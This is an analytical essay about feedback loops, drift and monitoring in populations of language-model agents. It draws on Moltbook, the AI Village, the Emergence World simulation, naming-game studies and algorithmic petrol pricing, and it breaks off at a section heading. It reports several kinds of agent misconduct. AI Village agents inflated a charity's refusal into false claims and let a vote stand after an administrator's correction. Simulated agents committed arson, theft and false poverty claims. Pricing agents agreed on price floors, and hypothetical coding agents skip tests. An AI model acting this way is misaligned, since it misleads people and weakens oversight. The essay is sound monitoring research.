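Discussions on Moltbook, a forum with tens of thousands of agents, tend to die out quickly, which suggests that most loops between agents do not have a gain above 1. Eziz (2026) reconstructed the discussions from the forum's first week in *Fast Response or Silence*. Among posts that received any comments, the average post drew 5.57 direct replies. Each of those comments drew 0.153 replies on average, and each reply to a comment drew only 0.008. That gives 5.57 comments at the first level, 0.85 at the second and less than 0.01 at the third, or about 6.4 in all. If each comment had drawn 0.9 replies at every level, the same post would have had about 56 comments.

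Only 9.6% of comments received any reply, compared with 36.2% in a small sample from Reddit. Half of the replies came within five seconds. Eziz cautions that Moltbook's ranking of posts, limits on posting or the scheduling of agents could also produce this pattern of few but fast replies. The measured gain depends on both the agents and the platform. A forum that notified agents of every reply and woke them to answer might have a much higher gain with the same models.

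The later data also show damping. In a runaway loop with a constant gain, a discussion would grow by the same percentage every half-hour. De Marzo and colleagues found that this percentage fell as Moltbook posts got older, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the post. A discussion's percentage growth at ten hours would then be a tenth of what it was at one hour. Their fitted curve is somewhat steeper, with an exponent of −1.23, which would make it about a seventeenth. Seven monthly samples from February to August gave much the same result. Most posts went quiet within a few hours, though some kept attracting comments for days.

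Threads also stayed shallow. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three deep and rarely more than seven. Larger discussions had more replies side by side, but their chains were hardly any longer.

These results exclude the posts where a runaway loop would be most likely to appear. For the analysis of threads and timing, De Marzo and colleagues left out posts with 100 or more comments because their data on those posts might be incomplete. Such posts are only 0.49% of the total but contain about 62% of all comments, and the largest has more than 113,000. The researchers also removed posts that a few accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. That was sensible for a study of ordinary discussion, and much of the flooding probably came from scripts that weren't responding to anything. But the same exclusions might well have removed two agents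 stuck replying to each other thousands of times.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also measures how quickly conversations fade. Li compared threads begun by accounts that posted irregularly, which he took as a sign of human involvement, with threads begun by accounts that posted on a regular schedule. He reports a half-life of 0.58 replies for threads from the irregular accounts and 0.72 for threads from the regular ones. A signal that halves every h replies has a gain of 2^(−1/h) per reply, so these half-lives correspond to gains of about 0.30 and 0.38.

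However, this decay was in the length of the text. In threads with apparent human involvement, posts averaged 119 words, first-level replies 65 and second-level replies 16. In the other threads, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. The half-life of 0.72 replies fits these other threads poorly, since it would leave about 10 words at the second level. The averages also come from only 267 threads. A short reply such as "yes, I installed it too" might influence the next reader more than a long essay. Eziz's reply counts are therefore better evidence about gain, and they point to a lower value.

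Together, the studies make it fairly clear that an ordinary remark on Moltbook seldom sets off a long exchange. They are weaker evidence about how ideas spread, because reply counts miss agents that take up a claim in a new post. Averages can also hide a small number of very active accounts. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.9% of Moltbook's agents formed a core with a large share of all connections. The gain among those agents could be quite different from the average.

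### Loops through money, code and stored memory

An agent can end a conversation by not answering, but it can't ignore a fall in the price of something it must sell or the failure of a program it depends on. Low gain in conversation is therefore weak evidence that gain is also low in loops that run through markets or software.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Hammond and colleagues cite later studies which found that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The programs traded much faster than the people overseeing them could react. An exchange eventually has to interrupt a loop like this from outside, and trading did stop briefly that day. Hammond and colleagues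 suggest similar pauses for other groups of agents, along with returning agents to earlier strategies, spreading out updates and limiting how many agents can interact. Limiting the number of agents lowers the gain directly, as in the example where four agents corrected an error and ten made it worse.

Code can keep a loop running after the model has stopped monitoring it. An agent on a forum has to generate each reply, and may notice as it does that the discussion is unproductive. The agents in the job-queue experiment had let background programs decide whether to repeat the request, and those programs could repeat it without calling a model again.

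Stored memory changes the arithmetic itself, as the wiki shows. De Marzo and colleagues looked at cases where the wiki's agents had two ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If ρ is the share of form A already on a page, the next agent writes A with probability

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B the reverse. This has the same form as the loop equation, with e = μ_A and g = 1 − μ_A − μ_B. On the researchers' figures, the average gain is 0.91 for names that the agents had coined on the wiki, 0.77 for near-synonyms and 0.72 for habits such as capitalisation. All of these are below 1, so any early lead should eventually fade.

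If each agent saw only what the previous one had written, the first agent's influence would fade quickly. With a gain of 0.91, less than a thousandth of it would be left after 75 more agents. But a page keeps what earlier agents wrote, and the more uses it holds, the less a new one changes the share of each form. Suppose the first agent writes "#4" and the two forms are otherwise equally likely. With the same gain, the expected share of "#4" is still about 84% once the page contains 100 uses, compared with 50% if the first choice had made no difference. For a habit with a gain of 0.72, it is about 65%. Most of the wiki's pages were active for only an hour or so, and few can have accumulated that many uses. On a page that agents consult for months, however, an accidental first choice could persist long after the agent that made it has stopped running.

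## Gradual drift in a population of agents

Drift is a gradual change in how a population of agents behaves that no single event or decision explains. Suppose the agents that maintain a large code repository explain most of their edits in January and hardly any in June, although nobody told them to stop. At least four processes could produce this change.

One possible cause of a drift toward shorter edit explanations is chance copying. Long and short explanations may work equally well, with each agent imitating whichever it saw last, until short ones happen to become the norm. Another is selection by reward or attention, for instance if reviewers approve edits with short explanations sooner and other agents then see more of them. The agents may also be reverting to their model's built-in tendency toward brevity as months of other text weaken the effect of the operators' request for detail.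 Finally, errors can build up in memory. An agent may have saved the rule "explain every edit unless it is trivial" and later condensed it to "explanations optional".

### When careful agents leave

The average can also change because the mix of agents changes. Suppose 500 careful agents on a platform break a rule in 2% of their actions and 500 careless ones do so in 8%, for an average of 5%. If 400 of the careful agents leave, the average for the remaining 600 is (100 × 2% + 500 × 8%) / 600 = 7%, though no agent has changed its behavior. At 100 actions per agent per day, the total number of violations falls from 5,000 to 4,200 a day.

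The average also rises to 7% if all 500 careful agents stay but act only a fifth as often.

An observer can rule out turnover as the cause of a change in the average by following the same agents over time. On Moltbook, where activity fell sharply after the launch, most of the agents counted in a February average were no longer active by August. Following the same accounts is not quite enough, because an operator can switch an account to another model without outsiders knowing.

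### Consensus by chance

Agents can come to agree on something that none of them prefers. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains how this happens, using a mathematical model of the naming game, a standard task in research on conventions. In the game, a group of agents chooses a name for an object from a fixed list of labels. No label is better than the others, and nobody rewards the agents for agreeing.

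In the model, each agent has a certain probability of using each label. At every step, one random agent speaks and another listens. The speaker picks a label according to its probabilities, and the listener adjusts its own probability for each label:

x_new = (1 − α) x_old + α y

Here y is 1 for the label the listener heard and 0 for the rest, and α, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which agents adapt. With α = 0.2, if a listener is undecided between A and B and then hears A, its probability for A rises from 50% to 60%, which makes it slightly more likely to pass A on.

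If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, a population that started at 50% would stay there. It moves because an undecided speaker still has to name one label, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. A and B are equally likely to be named, so the movements cancel out on average over many runs, but within a single run they add up like the steps of a random walk. Once nearly every agent uses A, B is rarely named, so there is little to move the population back. If listeners copy what they hear (α = 1), consensus is certain, and each label's chance of winning equals its share at the start. For smaller values of α, Tanaka relies on approximations and simulations. The process is called "memetic drift", using the narrower sense of drift from genetics, which refers only to chance.

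Larger populations take longer to agree. One interaction changes one listener, so in a population of N agents it moves the average by at most α/N. Steps in opposite directions cancel, but their squares do not, so the pace depends on α²/N². Tanaka measures agreement by adding up the squares of the labels' average shares. This gives 1/K when K labels are equally common and 1 when everyone uses the same one. From an even start, the measure rises on average by

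(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K)

per interaction, and the number of interactions needed for consensus is roughly proportional to N²/α². Doubling the population therefore quadruples the total and doubles the number per agent. If listeners hear m labels at a time, the process is m times slower, because a larger sample is a better guide to the speaker's actual probabilities.

Tanaka tested the scaling on groups of N = 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three meaningless labels such as "vokhg", and each agent's prompt listed the last ten labels it had observed. With both models, the early rise in agreement shrank roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions before consensus grew roughly as N². Each combination of model and group size had only five runs, and the consensus times leave out slow runs that had not reached consensus by the end. This omission probably lowers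 the measured times most for the largest groups, because run length grew in proportion to N while the predicted time grows as N².

In this model the loop gain is exactly 1, so a chance lead neither grows nor fades on average. On the wiki in the previous section the gain was below 1, because agents sometimes used the rarer form of a name unprompted. This would tend to keep both forms in use, so purely random copying may be less common outside the laboratory than we would expect from the naming game.

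### Slight preferences in large groups

Real models usually have some preference, however weak. Tanaka represents it by multiplying the speaker's odds of choosing the favoured label by e^h, where h is small. With two labels that start level, the favoured one wins with a probability of approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

if speakers send one label at a time. Take h = 0.01 and α = 0.2. An undecided agent picks the favoured label 50.25% of the time, and an observer would need about 160,000 choices before that excess reached two standard errors. In a group of 8 agents the label wins about 60% of the time, in a group of 100 over 99%, and in a group of 800 practically always. The chance movements shrink as the population grows, but the preference pushes in the same direction at every step.

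GPT-4o agents showed this pattern when they had to choose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. A developer who sees outcomes vary in small test groups could therefore conclude that a new model has no preference, even though large populations would all settle on the same answer.

The formula assumes that every agent is equally likely to hear every other. On a forum where a few accounts write most of the posts, the effective population is probably closer to the number of those accounts, which would increase the effect of chance. Comparing separate populations helps to distinguish chance from a shared preference, since a shared preference should produce the same winner in each population, while chance should produce different ones. Moltbook has only one history, so observers cannot make that comparison there.

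### Values that agents never adopted

Some built-in preferences are strong enough to show before agents have had time to influence each other. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds of real participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each agent also received a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values. Each agent then had about six one-on-one conversations with other agents on topics such as the retirement age. After each conversation, the agent saved a summary that included the conversation's estimated effect on its values.

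A language model judged which values the agents expressed. In the first two conversations, only 44% of agents on GPT-4o, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% on the small open model Gemma-4-E4B clearly expressed the values they had received. Only 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4%, respectively, changed position between those conversations and the complete history, by the same strict standard.

The researchers assigned a combination of traditional and survival values to 10% of the agents, but at the end the judge found it in 18% of the agents on GPT-4o, 37% on Gemini and 39% on Gemma. Most of this gap was there from the start, so comparing only the instructions with the outcome could give the false impression that months of discussion had pushed the population towards these values. An observer who took the first week's behaviour as normal would see a stable population and miss that its agents had never followed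 their instructions.

Agents seem to have departed from their assigned values partly because of their instructions. In a smaller test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from the instructions and kept only the assigned values. The share of agents that expressed those values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Agents instructed to be persuasive were especially likely to depart from their assigned values.

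These results are weaker evidence that values remain stable over long periods. Six is a small number of conversations, and the complete history includes the first two, which makes later changes look smaller. The judge's labels are also approximate, as Atif and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rewards and imitation

Selection can change a population in two ways. Agents may adjust their behaviour to earn rewards, or the agents that already behave in a favoured way may gain more partners and readers. In the second case no individual has to change, as when the careful agents in the earlier example became less active.

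*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) studied both ways in populations of 12 agents running on small models. In each of 20 rounds, the agents played a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 units and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each contributed unit therefore returned only 0.4 units to its contributor, although the group gained 0.6 overall.

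In some versions, agents rated their groupmates, and good ratings made it easier to join groups later. As intended, agents who gave less than their groupmates got worse ratings and then had fewer opportunities to form groups, but this barely changed what they gave in the next round. The estimated correction was 0.068, and letting the group talk before contributing added another 0.390 to it. Discussion also brought agents' estimates of a typical contribution closer together. Their standard deviation fell from 0.85 units in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three, compared with a fall from 0.74 to 0.32 in groups without discussion or partner choice.

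As in the pricing experiments, the same behaviour could have several causes, here imitation, a shared sense of what is right, or a wish for better partners. To distinguish between them, Muralidharan and colleagues asked agents privately what others usually gave and what one ought to give. Asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units with all four models, partly because the agents saw their own answers again in later rounds. Surveying agents to detect drift could cause drift in the same way.

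Li and colleagues used Moltbook's votes to test for selection outside the laboratory. They measured how similar two posts were by representing each post's meaning as a list of numbers. They then divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next ten posts were closer to the highest-scoring 30% of a block than to the lowest-scoring 30%. On average, the next posts were no closer to the highest-scoring ones, and randomly reassigning the scores gave almost the same results, so the votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next.

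Li and colleagues also found no sign of imitation. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and the later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on. Agents with at least ten posts were as likely to move away from the forum's average content as towards it, and the busiest agents changed least. The average soon stabilized, but individual posts remained very different from each other.

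The groups in the public goods game had to agree on one number and heard each other's arguments immediately before choosing it. Moltbook's agents write about whatever their operators and models lead them to, and an agent that does not retrieve its old scores can hardly learn from them. The study also covers at most a little over three weeks, and similarity of meaning is a poor measure of some habits. For example, a population could gradually stop checking its sources while still writing about the same subjects.

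### Errors in summarised memory

An agent can change its behaviour without copying anyone if it misremembers its own past. The clearest examples come from the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents on different models share a chat and work on common goals for eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, which it reads at the start of the next session.

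Summaries tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them. If each successive summary had a 90% chance of preserving a caveat, the caveat would survive ten summaries about 35% of the time and twenty about 12% of the time. Once the caveat is gone, the agent has no reason to restore it without going back to the original record. The Village's agents can search their history, but according to Kozobarich they seldom do.

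In one case, agents offered charities a website they had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the site was useful and saved a note in memory to mention this in all later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer's teams used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The errors made each version more persuasive than the last, since the agents were writing notes for a sales pitch.

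Corrections from outside do not always last either. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, a technical fault led the others to vote out an agent called Claude Code. An administrator explained the fault the next day. The agents acknowledged the explanation but let the vote stand, and one later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The Village is not a controlled experiment, and Kozobarich gives no rate for such errors, so these cases show how memory can cause drift but not how often it does. An operator who has kept both an agent's summaries and its original logs could find the errors by comparing them.

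### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents change their behavior to match the agents around them. The study ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools and several kinds of memory, and could vote on new rules. They had to buy energy with credits, and an agent whose energy ran out died. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Their instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, but also warned that physical violence was a crime.

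Four of the towns each used a single model. The fifth had two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, none did in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, and three did in the mixed one. The share of actions that broke the rules also depended on the town:

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town | Violations in mixed town |
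|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Akkil and colleagues call this pattern "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Their evidence for Claude is 3 violations in 8,168 actions. All three came from one agent, Kade, on day 10, after Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had twice burned down Kade's home. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The threat arguably should not count, since the stated definition of a violation covers only punching, theft and arson.

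Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed town. If its underlying rate were the same in both, all three violations would still fall in the mixed town about one time in three, because it took more actions there. That calculation treats the violations as independent, but they were part of one episode, so the difference between the towns is even weaker evidence of a change in Kade's behavior. All three violations were also against the same target, which looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a new norm.

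The figures for GPT-5-mini are even weaker evidence, because a rate of 0.4% would have produced about four violations instead of five. Gemini's average combines three agents that broke the rules at very different rates: Flora in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. The counts are also uncertain, since the paper reports 28 arson attacks by Flora in one place and 56 in another.

The drop in Grok's violation rate is too large to be chance. At the rate from the Grok town, its agents would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed town instead of 10. But Grok's agents also had different roles in the two towns. Anchor's instructions were to provoke disagreement, by physical confrontation if necessary. Anchor ran on Grok in the Grok town, where it was in the first fights, but on Gemini in the mixed town. The Grok town also died out within the first week, so its rate covers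 a much shorter period. And since much of the violence there was retaliation, Grok's agents may have had fewer occasions to retaliate in the mixed town. In that case, their surroundings affected them through a feedback loop rather than by changing what they regarded as acceptable.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by moving an agent to a more violent town and later moving it back, keeping its model and role the same. If it continued to break rules among its old neighbours, its own behaviour would have changed. If it stopped, it had probably been reacting to provocation. They would have to repeat this many times, because a single early fight can alter a whole run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found similar overall outcomes, but their figures come from one representative run of each, and they caution against drawing causal conclusions about the models.

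The rates in the table are also totals for whole runs, so they cannot show a gradual change. The daily counts are more informative, but they depend on which agents were still alive. Violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues think might reflect growing restraint. But seven of the ten agents died, so the town may instead have lost some of its offenders.

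The Claude town offers a better view of change over time, because all ten agents survived, nobody joined and the model stayed the same. A language model searched the town's logs for deception and flagged nothing from 29 March to 6 April, then 29 actions from 7 to 14 April. The researchers confirmed that 18 of these were false claims of poverty by agents begging for credits while they still had some. The other 11 belonged to two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would respond. The 29 actions came from only about six episodes in a single run, so the rise may not recur. The town's count of punches, thefts and fires stayed at zero throughout.

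## Why collective effects surface late

The study that found 29 deceptive-looking actions in the Claude town had the complete logs of all ten agents and could search them together. On a shared platform, different companies and operators hold the logs, and most look only at their own agents.

Suppose 1,000 coding agents each make 20 changes a day to a large repository and skip the tests on 5% of them. An average agent then skips the tests once a day, so the group produces 1,000 untested changes. A maintenance team can check 1,050 a day, so it keeps up. If the rate rises to 5.5%, an average agent skips the tests 1.1 times a day. Nobody could spot that increase in one agent's log, because its daily count already varied between about zero and three. But the team now gets 1,100 untested changes a day, and its backlog grows by 50 every day.

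The argument that such effects surface late has four premises:

1. Each agent's change lies within its normal variation.
2. The changes line up or feed each other, so they do not cancel out.
3. The harm depends on the total.
4. Checks look at agents one at a time.

When all four premises are true, harm can grow for a long time before any check detects it. But each premise is false in some cases, and the argument fails in those cases.

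### Changes too small to notice in one agent

Whether an observer can tell a change from normal variation depends on how much data they have. Because an agent is software, its operator can run a copy of it thousands of times in an afternoon, which gives a far more precise measure of how often it skips the tests than a daily log does. An operator who checks might therefore detect even a tiny change.

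This works only if the copy encounters what the original encountered. If the agent changed because of what it read on the platform, a fresh copy with an empty memory may behave as the agent did on its first day. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) gives an example from the naming game, which Tanaka also studied. In this version, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five rounds but does not mention that it belongs to a population.

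The standard experiment had 24 agents and ten letters. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the agents came to agree on a single letter, and populations of up to 200 agents did so at a similar pace.

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference among the ten at the start. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves and 48.7% of second moves, both consistent with an even split. On the third move the share was 56.3%. By then the agents had different histories, and they treated the two letters differently. After failing to match with M and then with Q, agents returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, they returned to Q only 45% of the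 time. As more agents chose M, others succeeded with it more often, until everyone used it.

An operator who tested only first moves would have found no bias, however many tests they ran. Testing the right histories would have revealed it, but with ten letters and a memory of five rounds there are ten billion possible histories, and an agent that reads a forum can have far more.

Critics have objected that such results are "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning the models might only be repeating what they learned about naming games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) acknowledges that more work is needed. The objection matters for whether agents really invent conventions, but it matters less for monitoring, since a test of first moves would miss the bias wherever it came from.

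The first premise is therefore most plausible for changes that depend on an agent's history. If a new version of a model skips tests more often from the start, ordinary testing before release could reveal this.

### Changes that line up

A thousand small changes will not add up to much if they are independent. If each agent's rate of skipped tests moved half a percentage point up or down at random, the group's daily total of skipped tests would typically change by only about three. Feedback doesn't always make small changes add up either, as the short conversations on Moltbook show. The second premise therefore depends on something moving the changes in the same direction.

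Agents' changes can line up because the agents share a model or instruction file, or because of the other causes of drift. They can also line up because agents respond to how many others have already acted. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic account of this last effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person does.

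His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join if one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter. Raising one person's threshold by one therefore reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

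When agents copy a shortcut once enough others are using it, a small change to one agent could affect many. If an operator edits one agent's instructions so that it needs one example instead of two, a shortcut that only one agent had been using could spread to a hundred. The edited agent's log would show that it had become slightly less cautious, and the other 99 logs would show no change in how those agents decide.

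Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is at most x. If 30% have acted and 40% have thresholds of 30% or less, then 40% will have acted by the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r.

The even spread of thresholds in the first example is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. An observer who knew the average threshold would not have predicted this jump. Granovetter remarks that the cause would seem too insignificant for anyone to connect it with the effect.

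The model assumes, however, that everyone follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) allowed people to make occasional mistakes, at an average rate of about 3%, and found that this made crowds more predictable. They drew random crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds rioted almost completely and the others stalled. With mistakes, practically every crowd rioted completely within 25 steps, because someone would eventually act before their threshold was reached and get a stalled riot going again. Crowds of 1,000 took about 10 steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

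Language models choose partly at random, so this version probably fits agents better. It weakens the idea that one agent's threshold can determine what happens on a large platform, but it doesn't make the outcome easier to see in the agents' records. Forecasting the outcome would require the thresholds of the whole population, which no one knows. Macy and Evtushenko also found that mistakes can set off a cascade in a group where nobody is willing to act first. Investigators who looked for the agent that started such a cascade would find one that had acted by chance.

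Some experimental evidence suggests that populations of language-model agents have tipping points. Once a population had settled on Q or M, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. Converting everyone took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from groups of 48 agents on Llama 3, so a single agent was enough. On Llama 3.1, populations that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any outside pressure. In a comparable experiment with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the tipping point was about 25%.

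A population that agrees on the weaker letter looks just as unanimous as one that agrees on the stronger letter, so observers cannot tell from the level of agreement how close the group is to tipping. But the conditions favoured a takeover, because the agents remembered only their last three to five rounds, met at random and all ran on the same model. Agents with longer memories, or with instructions from their operators, would probably be harder to convert.

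### Harm that depends on the total

The argument does not apply to harms that don't depend on totals, including some of the worst an agent can do. If an agent deletes a customer database, the customer will notice, and the log will show which agent did it.

Where harm does depend on the total, it can be easy to see. The maintenance team in the example would notice its growing backlog within weeks. But people can see a total without understanding what is behind it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the bookings as real demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables. They can see the empty tables, but each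 system has done what its designers specified, so checking the systems one by one would not show what went wrong.

The example is invented, but something similar may have happened in Germany's petrol market, where the total was public. Since August 2013, petrol stations there have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price data to work out how the software had affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

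No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. If at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks, they classed the station as an adopter. Most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the software was becoming available.

Well-run stations might be both more profitable and more likely to buy new software, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Such a decision makes a given station more likely to adopt but should not depend on how well that station is run.

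Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted, compared with markets where none did, but did not rise if only some adopted. The estimates have changed between versions. For markets where both of two stations adopted, the increase was 28% in a 2020 working paper by Assad and 38% in a January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which also reported an average of about 9% across all adopters.

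According to the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after every station in a market had adopted the programs. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station that cut its price would therefore gain few customers before its rival did the same. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn that undercutting doesn't pay.

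The software had no effect on margins when only one station used it but raised them considerably when its rivals used it too, so a trial at a single station would have missed the effect. Even a check of the whole market would have found nothing if it ended after six months. Although every price was on record, the first estimates came out about three years after most of the adopting stations had started using the software. Part of that delay was the time academic research takes, but the lack of a record of which stations used the software must have added to it.

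Drivers were also unlikely to notice. According to the draft, prices rose by 4 cents per litre where there were two stations and both adopted, which adds about 2 euros to the price of a 50-litre tank. Petrol prices vary by more than that for many other reasons.

The case is weaker as evidence of collusion. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. Adoption was inferred from the same kind of price data used to measure its effects, and the data cannot show whether rival stations had bought the same program. The programs were also not language-model agents, which can start with knowledge of pricing strategy from their training. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round, so a delay of a year may not be typical of such agents.

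### Checks on one agent at a time

The fourth premise is the easiest to change. A company that runs all the agents can combine their logs at any time, and platforms already pool data from many accounts to find spam or monitor server load. If late detection resulted only from a habit of looking at agents separately, pooling their data would solve it.

Whether that is possible depends on who controls the agents. In a study for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the first, the organisation doesn't have to check agents separately. In the other two, no organisation controls the whole system, and failures between agents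 may be beyond any one organisation's controls. A platform can still add up what agents post, but not the tests they skip on their operators' machines.

Testing a single agent can show how it would behave among others. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any program that punishes rivals for cutting prices. Such a test needs the right simulated rivals, however, and a program that keeps learning may pass and later learn to punish price cuts.

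### The delay in numbers

To see how much time pooling records can save, suppose an observer of the coding agents knows that the normal rate of skipped tests is 5% and wants to detect any rise to 5.5% as soon as possible.

In a standard method, the observer keeps a running score. For each change an agent makes, the observer adds the logarithm of the observation's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. A skipped test adds ln(0.055/0.05), or about 0.095. A change with tests adds ln(0.945/0.95), or about −0.005. If the score would fall below zero, the observer resets it to zero.

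At the old rate, 1,000 changes include about 50 skipped tests, and the score tends to fall by about 0.25. At the new rate there are about 55, and the score tends to rise by about 0.26. The average rise per observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from one process reveal that they did not come from another:

D = 0.055 ln(0.055/0.05) + 0.945 ln(0.945/0.95) ≈ 0.000255

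The observer raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. If nothing has changed, the probability that a score starting from zero ever climbs to h is at most about e^(−h). To keep false alarms down to one per A observations on average, it is enough to set the threshold at ln(A). The number of observations needed to detect a real change is then roughly

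n ≈ ln(A) / D

For one false alarm per million observations, ln(A) is 13.8, and n is about 54,000.

| Records the observer uses | Equivalent independent observations per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 | 2,700 days |
| 1,000 independent agents | 20,000 | 2.7 days |
| 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.05 | 390 | 140 days |

An operator who watches a single agent would need more than seven years, while someone with the records of all 1,000 agents would need less than three days if the agents act independently. The agents are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how many of their records the observer can see.

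The formula is conservative because, for such a small change, a threshold of 13.8 would produce far fewer than one false alarm per million observations. An observer who tuned the threshold more finely could cut the first two delays to roughly a third. Detecting the change in a single agent would still take a thousand times as long as detecting it in the pool.

The size of the change matters even more. If the rate doubled to 10%, about 670 observations would be enough, which is a month of one agent's work or less than an hour of the pool's. Halving a small change makes detection take about four times as long. Slow drift is therefore hard to catch early, when the change is still small.

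Correlation between agents removes much of the advantage of pooling. By the variance formula for correlated agents, a correlation of 0.05 between the agents each time they act makes the variance of the group's total about 51 times larger than if they were independent. The 1,000 agents are then equivalent to only about 1000/51, or 20, independent ones, and adding more would hardly help.

This last step, from 2.7 days to 140, is approximate because the formula for the delay assumes independent observations, and dividing the number of agents by 51 only roughly corrects for their correlation. The calculation also counts false alarms per million observations after that division, so an observer who accepted more false alarms would get an answer sooner. The correction assumes that the agents' choices are correlated only within a round. If a shared influence lasts for days, such as a popular post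 that many agents keep rereading, choices are also correlated across rounds, and the delay could be much longer. An observer who knew which agents had read the post could compare them with those that hadn't, which might shorten the delay considerably.

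## Two incidents of 2026: who could have seen what

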